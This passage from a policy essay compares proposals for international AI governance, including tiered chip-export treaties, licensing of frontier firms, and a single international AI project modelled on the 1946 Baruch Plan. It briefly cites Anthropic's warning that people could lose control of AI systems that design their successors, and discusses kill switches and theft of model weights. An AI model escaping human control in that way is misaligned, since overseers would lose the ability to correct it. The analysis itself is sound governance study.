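- All members would work together to keep high-risk AI away from non-members, mainly through export controls.

A state that joined would give up some freedom to regulate AI but keep the right to develop it. The main prohibition would apply to outsiders, whether or not they had agreed to it. Poorer members could choose among subsidised access to models, help adapting them to local needs, computing capacity, training and cash. A member that broke the rules could be expelled and lose access to the club's chips and software.

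The benefits have to be generous enough to attract members, but a state that received chips and model weights could leave the club and keep them. Giving access to a model that runs on somebody else's computers avoids this problem, but that access is worth less to the recipient, who can lose it at any time. O'Keefe wants the recipients to take the lead in deciding which benefits to ask for, and leaves open whether only democracies may join.

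Belfield turned a similar idea into something closer to an NPT for AI in a paper dated September 2024 and posted in July 2025. Under the proposed Secure Chips Agreement, the parties would not export large quantities of the latest AI chips to a state unless it complied with the safeguards of a new International AI Agency. To comply, a government would need to regulate frontier training runs at home and keep track of its chips. A state that failed to comply could regain access by correcting the problem.

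The agreement is modelled on Article III of the NPT, which makes nuclear exports conditional on safeguards. It has no equivalent of the article that limits the nuclear-weapon states to five, so Kenya could qualify on the same terms as France. Cost would mostly determine how states rank. Belfield estimates that by 2030 a frontier training run could use 2 × 10^29 FLOP and five gigawatts of power, after hundreds of billions of dollars of investment. Although the terms would be the same for every state, Belfield expects critics to call the agreement an unfair divide, as they do the NPT. The United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia, which buy many chips but had no effective frontier regulation when Belfield wrote, might be among the first to object.

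The division would be sharper if governments also adopted another of Belfield's proposals, a joint project in which the United States, its allies and Western companies would carry out frontier training runs. Belfield thinks a joint project with China is neither feasible nor desirable. States would then fall into three groups: those inside the project, those outside it that could import chips under safeguards, and those excluded from both.

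In a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025), arms control scholars Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe question whether the nuclear model suits AI at all. Inspectors at a nuclear power plant learn little about a country's tanks or aircraft, but the same AI model can serve a bank and an army, so inspectors who examined it closely enough to know its purpose might learn trade secrets and military plans. Vaynman and Volpe call this a "dead zone" for arms control and propose an "AI cartel" of leading states and companies that would set standards for telling military AI from civilian AI, such as separate hardware or watermarks.

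The cartel would rank states by whether they write the standards. Outsiders would not have to renounce any technology, but companies that ignored the standards could lose valuable government customers. The cartel would do little to prevent superintelligence, which a company could build in a civilian laboratory. The objection to inspections is much weaker for a treaty that limits training compute, which inspectors can check by counting chips, than for one that limits what states do with their models.

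### What would the lower tier get in return?

The nuclear bargain works partly because a country can have nuclear power without the dangerous equipment. According to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2024), the United States has nuclear energy arrangements with nearly 50 countries that are meant to let them run reactors on supplied fuel without enriching uranium themselves. Ordinary power generation doesn't use bomb-grade uranium, so the line between peaceful and military work is fairly clear.

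The nearest equivalent for AI is to let a country use finished models without training its own. The Washington think tank CNAS (2025) recommends that the United States support useful AI applications abroad to reduce other countries' demand for their own frontier computing power. According to Emery-Xu and colleagues, the success of NPT+ depends on whether this can work. If national economies need the same chips that train the most dangerous models, governments will not tolerate a ban on importing those chips.

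At present, the same chips can both train and run AI models. Suppose a country imported 10,000 H100s to run AI for its hospitals and ministries. At about 10^15 operations per second each, they could perform 10^26 operations in roughly four months, enough to train a very large model. As a partial solution, Belfield suggests selling some countries chips with limited connections between them, which is the closest equivalent in these proposals to supplying reactor fuel that is useless in a bomb. Such chips could still run models, but they would be much harder to link into the large clusters that frontier training needs.

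The other problem is that lower-tier states would depend on the upper tier for access to AI. In 2026 the US Commerce Department briefly moved to bar foreign nationals from using two frontier AI systems, then restored access at the end of June, according to *From Atoms for Peace to AI for Allies* (2026), an essay in Pakistan's Express Tribune. Universities and companies abroad had already built the models into their work. A model hosted in another country can stop working the day access is withdrawn, whereas a reactor can run for months on the fuel already inside it. If access is the lower tier's reward for giving up frontier AI, a treaty would need to specify when the upper tier may withdraw it and who could overrule that decision.

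### Export controls already rank countries

The United States has been sorting countries in this way without a treaty. The Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule would have divided the world into three groups, as the Carnegie Endowment (2025) explains. A few close allies would have faced almost no restrictions on advanced chips. China, Russia and other countries under American arms embargoes were already unable to buy them. Most states would have been in a middle group, with limits on their purchases. The rule was due to take effect on 15 May 2025, but the Trump administration abandoned it that month.

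A looser ranking followed, based on individual licences and deals. At a summit in India in February 2026, the White House technology chief, Michael Kratsios, rejected multilateral governance in favour of bilateral agreements, according to the Express Tribune essay. *A Peace Etched in Silicon* (Jerusalem Strategic Tribune, 2026) reports that Israel and Qatar joined the same American-led AI framework within 48 hours of each other in January. Even favoured partners may face limits, as CNAS advised Washington to help Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates build data centres, with safeguards to ensure that neither overtakes the United States in computing power.

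China is still the main target of the restrictions, though the rules it faces keep changing. Washington has restricted exports of the most advanced chips to China since October 2022. In 2025 it banned sales of Nvidia's H20, a less powerful chip designed for the Chinese market, then allowed them again within months in return for 15% of the revenue. The Express Tribune essay argues that no country can plan a health system or a research programme around rules that one government department can rewrite. In July 2026 Xi Jinping made a rival offer, announcing a new AI cooperation organisation with 29 founding members and promising developing countries 5,000 training places over five years.

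These controls already rank states, which weakens the complaint that a tiered treaty would create a hierarchy. Belfield makes this point about China, which would at least gain a way to earn access to advanced chips under a treaty. A treaty could also give other importers fixed criteria and a right to appeal. But they would have to accept as lawful a ranking they now only tolerate, and some may prefer to wait for another supplier.

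### Where would the line between the tiers run?

A state belongs to the NPT's upper tier if it exploded a nuclear device before a cut-off date, and a nuclear explosion is hard to mistake for anything else. That date had passed by the time the treaty opened for signature, so no state could qualify by hurrying to test a bomb. AI has no comparable event. Models improve gradually, private companies train them, and nobody has yet built the superintelligence the treaty would cover.

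Negotiators could admit states based on a past date, a compute threshold or a capability test, or they could follow Belfield and admit any state that complies with safeguards. Their choice would change which states qualify. The table's estimates for the end of 2026 are rough because companies often keep their training compute secret.

| Rule for entering the upper tier | Who would qualify now | How the group would change |
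|---|---|---|
| A developer in the state had trained a model above 10^25 FLOP by a past date | The United States and China, and possibly France | It would stay closed, even if other states caught up |
| A developer in the state has trained a model above 10^26 FLOP | The United States, and probably China | It would grow as computing became cheaper, unless the parties raised the threshold |
| A developer in the state has trained a model that matches expert virologists | The United States, and China if its models pass | It would grow faster, because better algorithms would also help |
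| A developer in the state has built superintelligence | Nobody | The first state to succeed would enter |
| The state complies with agreed safeguards | Any state that the inspecting agency approves | States could enter or leave after each review |

A cut-off date in the past would again remove the incentive to race for a place in the upper tier, but it would also freeze a ranking that is changing quickly. No developer had yet used 10^26 FLOP when Belfield wrote the paper, so a treaty with that threshold and a September 2024 cut-off would have had an empty upper tier. A state that reached the frontier a year after the cut-off would have the same grievance as India.

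A compute threshold without a cut-off date would let newcomers into the upper tier, but it would reward them for training models above the threshold, which the treaty is meant to discourage. It can also miss capable models. Vaynman and Volpe cite DeepSeek's models as competing effectively with Western ones, but DeepSeek-R1 would have fallen short of a threshold of 10^25 FLOP, so China would have needed another company's model to qualify.

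The treaty's compute limit would have to change over time, and negotiators might disagree about whether to raise or lower it. Belfield expects compute thresholds for domestic regulation to rise so that they keep covering only a few frontier systems. If a treaty limited the lower tier with the same rising threshold, it would preserve the leaders' rank, but lower-tier states could gradually do what the leaders had done a few years earlier. A limit meant to keep a dangerous ability out of the lower tier would have to fall as algorithms improved, like the limits in the MIRI draft.

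A capability test avoids this problem by measuring the danger more directly. But Belfield notes that developers sometimes learn what a model can do only after releasing it, so the results may come too late. The test would also have to distinguish training a model from having one. Once a company publishes a model's weights, any country with enough chips can run it, so a test that counted having a model could admit dozens of states that had never trained anything comparable.

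Any of these rules would also need a way to assign each model to a country. An American company might train a model in the Emirates using methods developed by its researchers in London. If models were assigned by where they were trained, the Emirates could enter the upper tier by hosting the data centre. If they were assigned by where the company is headquartered, Britain would get no credit for Google DeepMind's work in London.

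Admitting states based on their compliance makes these measurements less important, but it gives great power to whoever judges compliance. Poor states could qualify and still be unable to afford frontier training. Rich states might suspect that an agency dependent on American support would find fault with them for political reasons.

Negotiators could name the privileged states instead of using tests, as the United Nations Charter names the five permanent members of the Security Council. Today the list would probably contain the United States and China. If each could veto amendments, as nuclear-weapon states can under the NPT, a third state could join the list only if both agreed.

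## What if the treaty ranks companies instead of states?

A treaty that ranks states has to decide which country each model belongs to. Negotiators could avoid this problem by applying the rules to companies instead. Every firm would need a licence to train frontier models, firms in any country could apply for one, and no state would formally outrank another.

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) gave the first full account of such a system. National regulators would license firms. A new International AI Organization (IAIO), inspired by the bodies that set safety standards for aviation and shipping, would certify countries whose regulators did this properly. Certified countries would then restrict trade with the rest.

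The proposal sets minimum safety standards but does not limit capability, so a firm that met the standards could in principle get a licence to build superintelligence. Negotiators who wanted an equal ban could use the same licensing system and require every regulator to refuse such licences.

### From a licence to a trade ban

Suppose that a company in Indonesia wants to train a large model. Trager and colleagues sketch one set of rules, under which regulators would issue three kinds of licence:

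- The company would need a licence as an AI developer. To get it, the company would have to show that its systems were secure and that it had followed the rules in the past.
- The model would need a licence if its training used more than, say, 10^24 FLOP. Before training began, the company would tell the regulator which data, methods and chips it planned to use, and the company or an outside evaluator would assess the risks.
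- The data centre would need a licence if it had more than about 1,000 AI chips. Its operator would have to account for the chips it bought, report customers who trained frontier models, and refuse computing power to unlicensed firms and projects.

The example thresholds leave a gap because a site too small to need a licence could perform 10^24 operations in roughly 13 days, using 900 H100s at about 10^15 operations per second each. The MIRI draft, by comparison, would monitor any cluster more powerful than 16 H100s.

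The IAIO would examine Indonesia rather than the company, checking whether Indonesia had written the international standards into law and could enforce them. The Financial Action Task Force, which sets standards against money laundering, already does something similar when it assesses countries on 11 outcomes and puts those with weak controls on a grey or black list. If Indonesia lacked the expertise to monitor AI companies, it could ask the IAIO to do so but keep the power to punish them.

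If Indonesia failed the examination, certified states would refuse to import products whose supply chains included Indonesian AI. They could also withhold chips. A careful Indonesian company would lose its foreign customers because its government had regulated badly, so even this design sorts firms partly by country.

Trager and colleagues suggest making these trade restrictions a condition of certification, so that a state that kept trading with an uncertified partner would risk its own certificate. Governments usually need political will to punish a country that breaks an agreement, but under this rule they would need it to keep trading with that country. The weakness is that if a few large markets left, others could follow in a cascade.

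The penalty would also work much better against small countries than large ones. Certified states could manage without Indonesian AI, but companies all over the world build products with American models. If the United States lost its certificate, other governments would have to block a large share of the world's software or abandon the rule, and most would probably abandon it. Even against a small country, customs officers would struggle to tell which model had helped write a program. Trager and colleagues acknowledge that software is harder to control than physical goods.

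Later proposals have kept parts of this design. Belfield's Secure Chips Agreement uses the export restrictions without the import ban. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), a review that cites Trager and colleagues, recommends a Conditional AI Safety Treaty, under which a developer may continue only if it satisfies a regulator about the risk.

### Which firms would need a licence?

The main argument for licensing firms is that new ones can still legally enter the upper tier. The NPT permanently excluded India from its upper tier, whereas an Indian AI company that reached the frontier in 2030 could apply for a license on the same terms as Google. A country could also earn its certificate, lose it and earn it back.

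Licensing also puts the duties on the organisations that develop AI, and private companies carry out most frontier development. A national regulator could stop a particular training run much faster than an international agency that had to refer the matter to the UN Security Council.

Who would hold the licences depends heavily on the threshold. The table's estimates for the end of 2026 are rough because many developers do not publish their training compute. If a developer publishes a model's size and the amount of training data, a common rule of thumb for estimating compute is to count six operations per weight for each token (word fragment) of training text.

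| Licence threshold | Developers that would probably need a licence | Home countries |
|---|---|---|
| 10^24 FLOP | Those in the rows below, plus smaller developers such as the Technology Innovation Institute and the Swiss universities behind the Apertus model | United States, China, France, United Arab Emirates, Switzerland and several others |
| 10^25 FLOP | OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI, Alibaba, DeepSeek and Mistral | United States, China and France |
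| 10^26 FLOP | OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and perhaps one or more Chinese companies | United States and probably China |

At the frontier, then, equal rules for firms produce almost the same ranking as a treaty that named the United States and China. The Swiss universities could apply for a licence to train a model with 10^26 FLOP, but they would need more than 11,000 H100s running at full speed to finish within 100 days. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the chips alone would cost around $360 million.

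A government has a weaker complaint if its companies can't afford to compete than if the treaty forbids them to. In the first case, it can hope that costs will fall or that investors will arrive, and the treaty does nothing to prevent either. This is an advantage over the NPT, but it would be worth little if the leading companies built superintelligence before anyone else could raise the money.

The rules would not be fully neutral even in law. Trager and colleagues expect certification to be necessary for buying advanced chips but not sufficient, because exporting states already consider other factors. Even if China passed every IAIO examination, the United States could still stop Chinese companies from buying the best chips. A licence to train a frontier model would then be of limited use to them.

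States would not have equal influence over the standards either. Trager and colleagues suggest reserving seats on the IAIO's board for the countries with the most advanced AI industries, as the IAEA does for those most advanced in nuclear technology. The list would change as other countries caught up, and non-frontier states would also have representatives. But the countries with the most licensed firms would have extra power over licence requirements.

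### What AI companies have agreed to

*The AI accord leaves weapons out* (Mahmood, 2026) recounts that the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI called for slower frontier development in September 2026. The agreement that followed contains no slowdown and no licences. On 29 September President Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with the heads of the chipmaker Nvidia (Jensen Huang) and the AI developers xAI (Elon Musk), Anthropic (Dario Amodei), Meta (Mark Zuckerberg) and Google (Sundar Pichai). OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, also signed.

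The accord's title is misleading, because "super intelligence" is Trump's new name for AI in general. On the same day he ordered federal agencies to use it in place of "artificial intelligence", according to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. The accord covers companies that train and deploy frontier models, and each is supposed to have four layers of oversight:

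- internal controls that monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, including in cybersecurity, biology and chemistry
- an internal team that checks that the controls work
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator
- an independent committee of the board of directors, which receives the reports and makes sure that the company fixes any problems

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to update their safety standards. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it creates no legal duties. The text, which webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) quotes at length, says only that, over time, "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations". Amodei told reporters that the accord was just "a start", according to Basu's *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (2026).

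An organisation like the IAIO would not certify the United States on the basis of the accord, because it would look for a law and a regulator able to enforce it. Under the accord, auditors report to the company's own board, and nobody outside the company can refuse permission for a training run. Trump said he was considering a ten-person board to police AI safety but did not name any members, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026). All six companies are American, so the accord also does not cover their Chinese competitors.

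Anthropic had gone further on 4 June, when its essay *When AI builds itself* warned that people could lose control of AI systems that design their own successors. Scientific American quoted Anthropic as wanting the world to have "the option to slow or temporarily pause frontier AI development". A real pause would need several leading laboratories in more than one country to take part. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI* interprets this as a call for multilateral arms control.

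The compute threshold comes from the other document, the Advanced AI Framework, which Anthropic (2026) wrote primarily for the US federal government. According to *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments* (Constantin, 2026), the framework applies to models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP by companies with over $500 million in AI revenue or $1 billion in AI research spending. Governments could block or deter dangerous deployments of these models. This power applies later than a training licence, when the model already exists and its developer may be using it internally. Neither document proposes a treaty that licenses firms, though a treaty could combine the framework's threshold with the essay's requirement that several countries be involved.

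### Who would write the licensing rules?

Companies that already hold licences would have the most expertise and money for influencing the rules. Trager and colleagues call industry capture of standards bodies an ever-present concern. As one safeguard, they point to the Forest Stewardship Council, a timber certifier that divides voting power equally among chambers representing different interests. Their own paper is an example of industry's close involvement, since two of its twelve authors worked at Microsoft.

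Critics suspect the leading companies of wanting rules that are too strict, but also of wanting rules that are too weak. When Anthropic published its framework, Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) predicted accusations that the company was proposing strict rules to lock in its own dominance. In October, a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Washington leaked. The draft would have let the government block a model only if it posed an imminent threat of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or severe injury to more than 50 people, according to The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* (2026). Safety advocates said this would make a dangerous model harder to stop, and Anthropic promised to revise the bill (Stanciuc, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, 2026).

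The two complaints are compatible, because a leading company would benefit most from a licence that was expensive for newcomers to get and hard for a government to revoke. The episode doesn't show that Anthropic wanted this, and public criticism made it reconsider. But that criticism depended on a leak, and technical standards negotiated inside an international organisation might attract much less attention.

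Companies can also influence the national governments that would issue the licences. The Straits Times reported that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife gave $25 million in 2025 to MAGA Inc., a political committee aligned with Trump. If the American regulator answered to Trump, OpenAI would be asking for a licence from an administration whose supporters Brockman had helped to fund.

### Could governments shield their own firms?

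Trager and colleagues leave the inspection of companies to their home governments, because international inspectors with enough access to judge a frontier model might learn the methods used to build it, and those methods could then spread. An American agency would inspect OpenAI, and a Chinese agency would inspect DeepSeek. The IAIO would assess the two agencies, relying partly on information from their governments.

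A government that sees its leading AI company as a strategic asset has an incentive to overlook the company's violations. Its rivals have good reason to suspect that it does, and the suspicion alone could make the treaty collapse. If Beijing believed that American regulators were approving everything, it would have little reason to restrain Chinese companies.

Trager and colleagues offer a partial solution from aviation, where the US Federal Aviation Administration makes its own assessments of other countries' safety oversight. A leading state could likewise examine foreign AI regulators, or even demand direct monitoring of foreign companies as a condition of trade. They expect direct monitoring to be controversial and warn that it might make an IAIO certificate less valuable. Direct monitoring would also be unequal in practice, since the United States could impose such a condition on Indonesia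 much more easily than Indonesia could on the United States.

The proposal covers only civilian AI, so systems built under a state's direct authority for its armed forces or intelligence services would not need a licence. Trager and colleagues expected military arms control to take longer and thought civilian rules could serve as a testing ground. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) notes that laws in the jurisdictions it covers also often exempt defence and national security, with the European Union's AI Act as the clearest example.

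Civilian AI companies and military projects already overlap. According to the Council on Foreign Relations, Anthropic reportedly placed half a dozen engineers with the National Security Agency to work on offensive cyber operations. If an American regulator refused a company permission to train a dangerous model, the government could take over the project and continue it under military authority. China could do the same with a Chinese company, but a state without a frontier developer would have no project to take over. To close this loophole, a treaty would have to bind governments as well as companies, or license only a single international project.

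## Could one international body hold the only right to build advanced AI?

Under an international monopoly, every state would give up building the most advanced AI on its own, and a single licensed, jointly governed body would build it for all of them. The prohibition would apply equally to every state, as the one in the Chemical Weapons Convention does. Any inequality would come from how the members divided the votes, costs and computers.

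The United States proposed such a monopoly for nuclear energy in 1946, when it was the only country with atomic bombs. The plan failed within a year, and several of the objections other governments raised would also apply to AI.

### The atomic authority of 1946

A State Department committee under Dean Acheson asked a board of consultants, led by the public administrator David Lilienthal, how the world could control atomic energy. Their *Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (1946), better known as the Acheson-Lilienthal report, starts from the conclusion that no inspection system could give reasonable security if a treaty allowed national reactors for power but not for weapons. A reactor that produces heat can also produce plutonium for bombs, so inspectors would have to work out what each operator intended.

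The consultants proposed making the activity itself illegal for everyone except an international Atomic Development Authority. Anyone else's uranium mine would be a violation, whatever the owner planned to do with the ore, so inspectors would only need to find the mine. The consultants did not think a programme could stay secret all the way from mine to bomb, because it would need too many large and unusual plants.

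The Authority would have controlled the world's uranium and thorium, by purchase or lease, and run all the mines and refineries. It would also have owned the plants that enriched uranium, the reactors that made plutonium and the stockpiles of both. Only the Authority would have been allowed to do research on atomic explosives. The consultants wanted it to do this research because they expected an agency that only policed other people's work to fall behind quickly and miss new dangers.

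Nations and companies would have kept the safer work under licence, such as using radioactive tracers in medicine, running small research reactors and eventually generating electricity. The Authority would have leased them "denatured" fuel, which contained an added substance that made it hard to use in a bomb. The consultants thought a country that diverted the fuel from one power reactor might need two or three years to make a few weapons.

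The Authority could not have defended its plants against the army of the country they stood in, so the consultants wanted its charter to spread plants and stockpiles around the world in a strategic balance. A country that seized the plants on its own territory would gain little, because its rivals could use the ones on theirs. The report left the voting rules to later negotiators and suggested only that a UN organ, perhaps the Security Council, should oversee the Authority.

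### Why the Soviet Union refused

President Truman chose the financier Bernard Baruch to present the plan to the new UN Atomic Energy Commission on 14 June 1946. In his speech (Atomic Archive, *The Baruch Plan*, 1946), Baruch kept the Authority and most of its powers but added "immediate, swift, and sure punishment" for violators. The UN Charter let any of the five permanent members of the Security Council veto a punishment, and Baruch wanted to remove that veto in atomic matters. He thought there would be too little time for long debate, because a country that seized one of the Authority's plants might have a bomb within twelve months.

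The Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, would not give up the veto on sanctions. According to the record of the UN Security Council's *Hundred and Sixth Meeting* (1947), he agreed that the Council should punish violators but insisted that it do so under the Charter's existing rules. Baruch's push to remove the veto may have done serious diplomatic harm for very little benefit. Time's *Atomic Age* pointed out that a government prepared to commit a major violation would probably refuse its punishment too. Without a veto, the other powers could have voted to punish the Soviet Union, but they might have had to fight a war to enforce the decision.

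The two governments also disagreed about when the United States would give up its bombs. Baruch offered to stop making them and dispose of the existing ones only after the control system was working. Gromyko replied within five days with a draft convention that would ban the production and use of atomic weapons first. He later complained that the American plan would secure a monopoly for one country.

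The Acheson-Lilienthal report gives this complaint some support. The Authority would first have taken control of raw materials, which meant sending geologists into the Soviet Union and other countries. The United States might not have handed over its plants and bombs until years later. The report assured its American readers that if the plan broke down in the meantime, "we shall be in a favorable position with regard to atomic weapons".

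A third dispute was about who would control the Authority. Gromyko was willing to let an inspection agency with strictly limited powers decide some matters by majority. But the Authority would have owned mines and power plants, and in March 1947 he told the Security Council that the Soviet Union could not put its economy in the hands of a potentially hostile majority, according to the Wanganui Chronicle's *Russia Wants Atomic Bombs All Destroyed* (1947). The Soviet government had good reason to expect such a majority. When the Atomic Energy Commission voted on Baruch's proposals at the end of 1946, ten of its twelve members supported them, and the Soviet Union and Poland abstained.

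Better terms might not have changed the outcome. Stalin had started a crash programme to build a bomb in August 1945, according to the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*, which draws on documents from his archive. The cables show that Stalin and his foreign minister, Molotov, took the talks seriously as diplomacy. In November 1946 they added international inspection to their own proposal after Americans criticised it for having none. But forty years later Gromyko was certain that Stalin would never have given up building a Soviet bomb, and that Stalin expected Truman to keep the American ones. Gromyko's recollection is not a record of Stalin's decision, but it is consistent with the crash programme. By early 1947 the plan had effectively failed, according to the Department of Energy's *International control*.

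### A consortium with no rivals

The closest AI equivalent is the consortium proposed in *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis, 2023). AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is a loosely defined term that some developers use for AI that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work. The consortium would be the only body in the world allowed to train models above a compute threshold, with 10^24 FLOP as the suggested figure. Member states would order cloud-computing companies to prevent larger runs and would restrict chip exports to countries that stayed out. As with uranium mines in 1946, inspectors would not need to know the purpose of a large training run, because any such run outside the consortium would be illegal.

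The consortium would first try to build systems about as capable as GPT-4, a leading model in 2023, using designs that researchers could prove safe. It would then slowly build more capable systems. If it could not prove a design safe, it would stop and wait for a scientific breakthrough.

Hausenloy and colleagues would put the laboratory in a neutral country, such as Singapore, and cut it off from the internet. It would first build narrow AI systems for science and medicine. Members could share a discovery such as a new cancer treatment at almost no extra cost, but they would need a formula for dividing the later profits from general-purpose AI.

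The proposal contains no voting rule. *Taking control* (2023), which combines the consortium with a global cap on computing power, would let innovation proceed once "world leaders and AI experts" had judged it safe and beneficial, which could mean anything from two governments to almost two hundred. Hausenloy and colleagues also suggest that, for security reasons, many states could join the moratorium while only a few took part in the most advanced research. All members would then give up the same things, but the few doing the research would learn more from it.

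### A project with shares

The research organisation Forethought has published a much more concrete plan, *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026). It is modelled on Intelsat, which built the first global satellite communications network. States would invest in the project and have votes based on their shares. The note presents this as a tentative best guess whose details are almost certainly wrong. Forethought's earlier paper, *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance*, does not claim that Intelsat is clearly a better model than CERN, the European physics laboratory, where each member state has one vote.

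The nine founding members would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, which already share intelligence, and the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany, which are important to the chip industry. The United States would hold 52% of the shares and the other founders 15% between them. Another 10% would go to all countries in good standing, half of it divided equally and half by population. Other states and companies could buy the remaining 23%, but only states could vote.

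Members would need the project's approval to train a model with more than 10^27 FLOP, a threshold a thousand times higher than the consortium's. A non-member would be in good standing if it stayed below this limit and did not attack members. It would receive some of the profits, access to approved models and a promise that nobody would use the project's AI to violate its sovereignty. Other non-members would be shut out of AI-related trade.

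China could join but would not be a founder, because Forethought assumes the United States would not accept it as one. Forethought also leaves Taiwan out of the founding group, hoping to make China more likely to join. It concedes that such a small founding group is unjust to most of the world's people, but considers a UN-led project less feasible and more prone to deadlock in the Security Council.

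| | Atomic Development Authority | MAGIC | Forethought's project |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ownership | An international agency under the United Nations | A consortium of member states | Shareholding states and companies |
| Voting | Left to negotiators; Baruch ruled out a veto on punishment | No rule proposed | By shareholding, with two thirds needed for major decisions |
| Site | Plants spread among countries to keep a balance | One neutral site, or fewer than ten linked laboratories | Half the computing power in the United States, half in other founding states |
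| Benefits | Leased nuclear fuel, isotopes and power | Scientific results, and later economic gains, shared among members | Profits by shareholding, with 10% of shares for states in good standing |

### A rival project without a monopoly

Middle powers could instead build advanced AI together without asking anybody else to stop. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025), a memo co-written by Yoshua Bengio, sets out this option. Members would pool computers, researchers and data so that they would not depend on American or Chinese systems. The memo's precedents include the aircraft maker Airbus, which competes with an American company and has never had a monopoly.

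The members would start far behind. The United States controls about 75% of the world's AI computing capacity, China 15% and the European Union 5%, according to the Paris Peace Forum's memo summary, *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (2025). That leaves about a tenth for all countries other than the United States and China. These countries are stronger in talent, and *Can mid-sized economies come together to build frontier AI?* says that most of the world's top researchers come from them. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* expects five American companies alone to spend more than $700 billion on capital investment in 2026, much of it for AI, and doubts that any coalition of middle powers could match this.

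This project would reduce dependence on the two leaders, but it would do nothing to prevent superintelligence and could add another competitor to the race. It might still help bring about a monopoly. Forethought suggests that other democracies could threaten to build an "Airbus for AGI" if the United States refused to share control. A coalition with a working laboratory could make that threat more credibly, then offer to merge the laboratory into a joint project.

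### How the voting rule decides who is in charge

Suppose seven states set up a joint AI project. The numbers are invented. One rich state has the leading AI companies and pays 54% of the costs. A second AI power pays 25%. A poor state with more than half the members' combined population pays 5%, and four small states pay 4% each.

| Member | Votes by contribution | Votes by population | Votes with one per state |
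|---|---|---|---|
| Rich state | 54% | 15% | 14% |
| Second AI power | 25% | 25% | 14% |
| Populous poor state | 5% | 52% | 14% |
| Four small states together | 16% | 8% | 57% |

Under simple majority voting, the rich state controls the project alone if votes are weighted by money, and the populous state does if they are weighted by population. If each state has one vote, the four small states can outvote the others, though they have only 8% of the people and 16% of the money. Supporters of each rule can make it sound fair, so an agreement to govern the project jointly settles little about who would control it.

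A two-thirds requirement would prevent any one state from deciding alone. But if votes are proportional to contributions, the rich state could still block every decision, since the others hold only 46% of the votes. The members could also require a majority of both contributions and states. The rich state would then need at least three partners to pass a decision, and the small states could not pass one without it.

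Forethought's plan combines all three principles, though 90% of the shares are based on money. If every country were in good standing, India would receive just under 1% of the shares without buying any. With 52% of the vote, the United States could decide ordinary matters alone. Major decisions, such as releasing a model or changing the treaty, would need two thirds of the vote. The nine founders together would have 67%, barely enough to pass them.

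That protection could disappear, because shares held by companies carry no votes. If companies bought the whole 23% on offer, the United States would have 52 of the remaining 77 voting shares, or 67.5%, and could take even major decisions alone. The same would be true before anybody had bought those shares. Forethought's summary of the plan would prevent this by also requiring the consent of two thirds of the founders, so the United States would need at least five partners. The draft treaty attached to the summary omits that requirement.

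Members should also consider what happens when a vote fails. Baruch worried that a veto would protect a state that broke the rules. A veto on starting a larger training run would instead restrain the project, which could not start the run until its members agreed. The founders could therefore make dangerous steps hard to approve and easy to stop. Forethought's plan partly does this by giving the leaders of all founding states access to kill switches in the data centres.

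### Could anyone seize or steal the project's AI?

If an international project with a monopoly built a superintelligence, whoever controlled it might be able to dominate every other state, and members would have no rival laboratory to turn to. Forethought lists this concentration of power among its main hesitations and acknowledges that well-regulated private companies might spread power more widely. It replies that the likely alternative is a project under one government, and that partners who fear each other will demand checks, such as designing the project's AI not to be loyal to any single country or person.

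A host government might seize the facilities on its territory. A 1946 proposal would have balanced nuclear plants among countries so that no seizure gave one side a decisive lead. Forethought likewise proposes dividing the data centres among the founders. It also proposes encrypting the model's weights and splitting them up so that unlocking them would require two thirds of the founders, if engineers can make this work. This would protect a model in storage better than one in use, because the chips that run a model need its weights in a usable form. Balance may also matter less for AI than for plutonium, because a state that seized the most capable model could use it to improve its own AI while the others were still deciding how to respond.

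Theft is a different danger, because a thief can copy a model without removing it. Hausenloy and colleagues would limit the risk by isolating the laboratory, vetting and monitoring its staff, and dividing their work so that few people know all of it. One laboratory should be easier to guard than dozens of competing companies, but a single theft could end the monopoly.

A single laboratory could also make a mistake that nobody else could notice. Hausenloy and colleagues accept that a greater variety of research groups would probably make faster progress on safety. Their alternative, a network of fewer than ten laboratories with independent scientific leadership, would reduce this problem but give thieves more targets. Under either arrangement, researchers would not have to hurry to beat a competitor.

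### Would the leading state keep its lead?

The 1946 dispute over timing would return in any negotiation with China. American companies would keep their models, staff and chips while governments set up the joint body. Forethought's plan would then put half of the project's computing power in the United States, and Forethought suggests Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind as possible contractors. Forethought acknowledges that the plan would let the United States entrench its dominance. China could make nearly the same complaint that Gromyko did, that the plan gives one country a monopoly.

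Hausenloy and colleagues call for an immediate restriction on advanced AI development outside the consortium, which is closer to the Soviet order of events, with the ban first. If every state stopped large training runs on the same day, no company could extend its lead while diplomats negotiated voting rules. But the existing lead would remain, and states would have to trust the restriction before they had built the international institution meant to run it. Baruch rejected a bare ban on atomic bombs for that reason. Chip monitoring might make this easier for AI, because inspectors could start counting chips before states agreed on a voting rule.

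### Would a monopoly build what a ban would prevent?

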